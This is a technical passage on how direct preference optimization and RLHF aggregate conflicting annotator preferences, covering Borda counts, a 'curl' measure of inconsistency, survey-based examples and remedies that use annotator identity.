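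With unlimited data, the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the base model. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn from the dataset's distribution. In the pooled choices, the first response beats the second 49.8% of the time. Against the third, the first wins 57.5% of the time and the second 52.0%. The second response therefore has a higher Borda count than the first if the dataset rarely contains the third, and a lower one otherwise. If the first two are equally common, their ranking switches when the third makes up 3.7% of sampled responses, so raising its share from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse it.

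The flip hardly changes the policy. With a uniform base model and $\beta=1$, DPO makes the second response 0.4% more likely than the first when the third response's share of the dataset is 2%, and 0.06% less likely when that share is 4%. Even if all three responses are equally common in the dataset, the first is only about 7% more likely than the second. The policy that is best for the average reward makes the second response 65% more likely than the first.

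Most of the loss in this example therefore has a different cause. A choice records which response a person prefers but not how strongly. One type of person prefers the first response by 5 points and the other prefers the second by 6, and their choices almost cancel when pooled. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous comparisons can reveal the average reward.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated rewards for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. When all four answers were equally common as alternatives, the third had the highest Borda count, although "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the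 sampling probability between answers changed which one had the highest Borda count. The pairwise comparisons and their sampling were simulated.

Worst cases can be much more severe. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers users with different preferences and takes the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility each method delivers. For RLHF and DPO with a penalty on drift, the worst-case ratio depends on how the pairs are sampled. It can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility, or be unbounded.

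In October 2026, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separated this kind of misfit from the kind that Gopalan and colleagues had studied. Let $f(a,b)$ be the logarithm of the odds that people prefer $a$ to $b$. If a single score explains the preferences, $f(a,b)$ is a difference of two scores, so for any three responses

$$f(a,b)+f(b,c)+f(c,a)=0.$$

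The sum on the left is called the curl. In the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, the curl is zero because the preferences come from a single reward. A policy with one more parameter would fit those preferences exactly. For the two types of annotator, the curl is about $-0.23$, even though the majority preferences form a consistent order: second, first, third.

Wills and colleagues bound DPO's excess log loss by the sum of two terms. The first is the policy class's error in approximating the best single score, which larger networks can make as small as desired. The second is the average squared curl divided by 24, which larger networks cannot reduce. They also prove that a non-zero curl always leaves some excess loss if the predicted and true preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. In the annotator example with equal sampling, the second term is only about 0.0005.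 A policy can therefore predict the pooled choices almost perfectly and still be far from the one that serves the annotators best on average.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a developer can make a single score fit by drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently from two fixed distributions. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more common it is among preferred responses than among rejected ones. Because this score describes the two distributions, it reflects what people want only if the developer chose them well.

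Information about the annotators addresses the problem more directly. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same person, Shirali and colleagues can partly correct DPO for differences between people. If every type of annotator labels every pair, they can recover the best policy for the average reward, but their loss function uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that any loss function that trains the policy directly must ignore the other pairs to converge to that policy. Training a separate reward model for each type takes more computation but uses all the comparisons.
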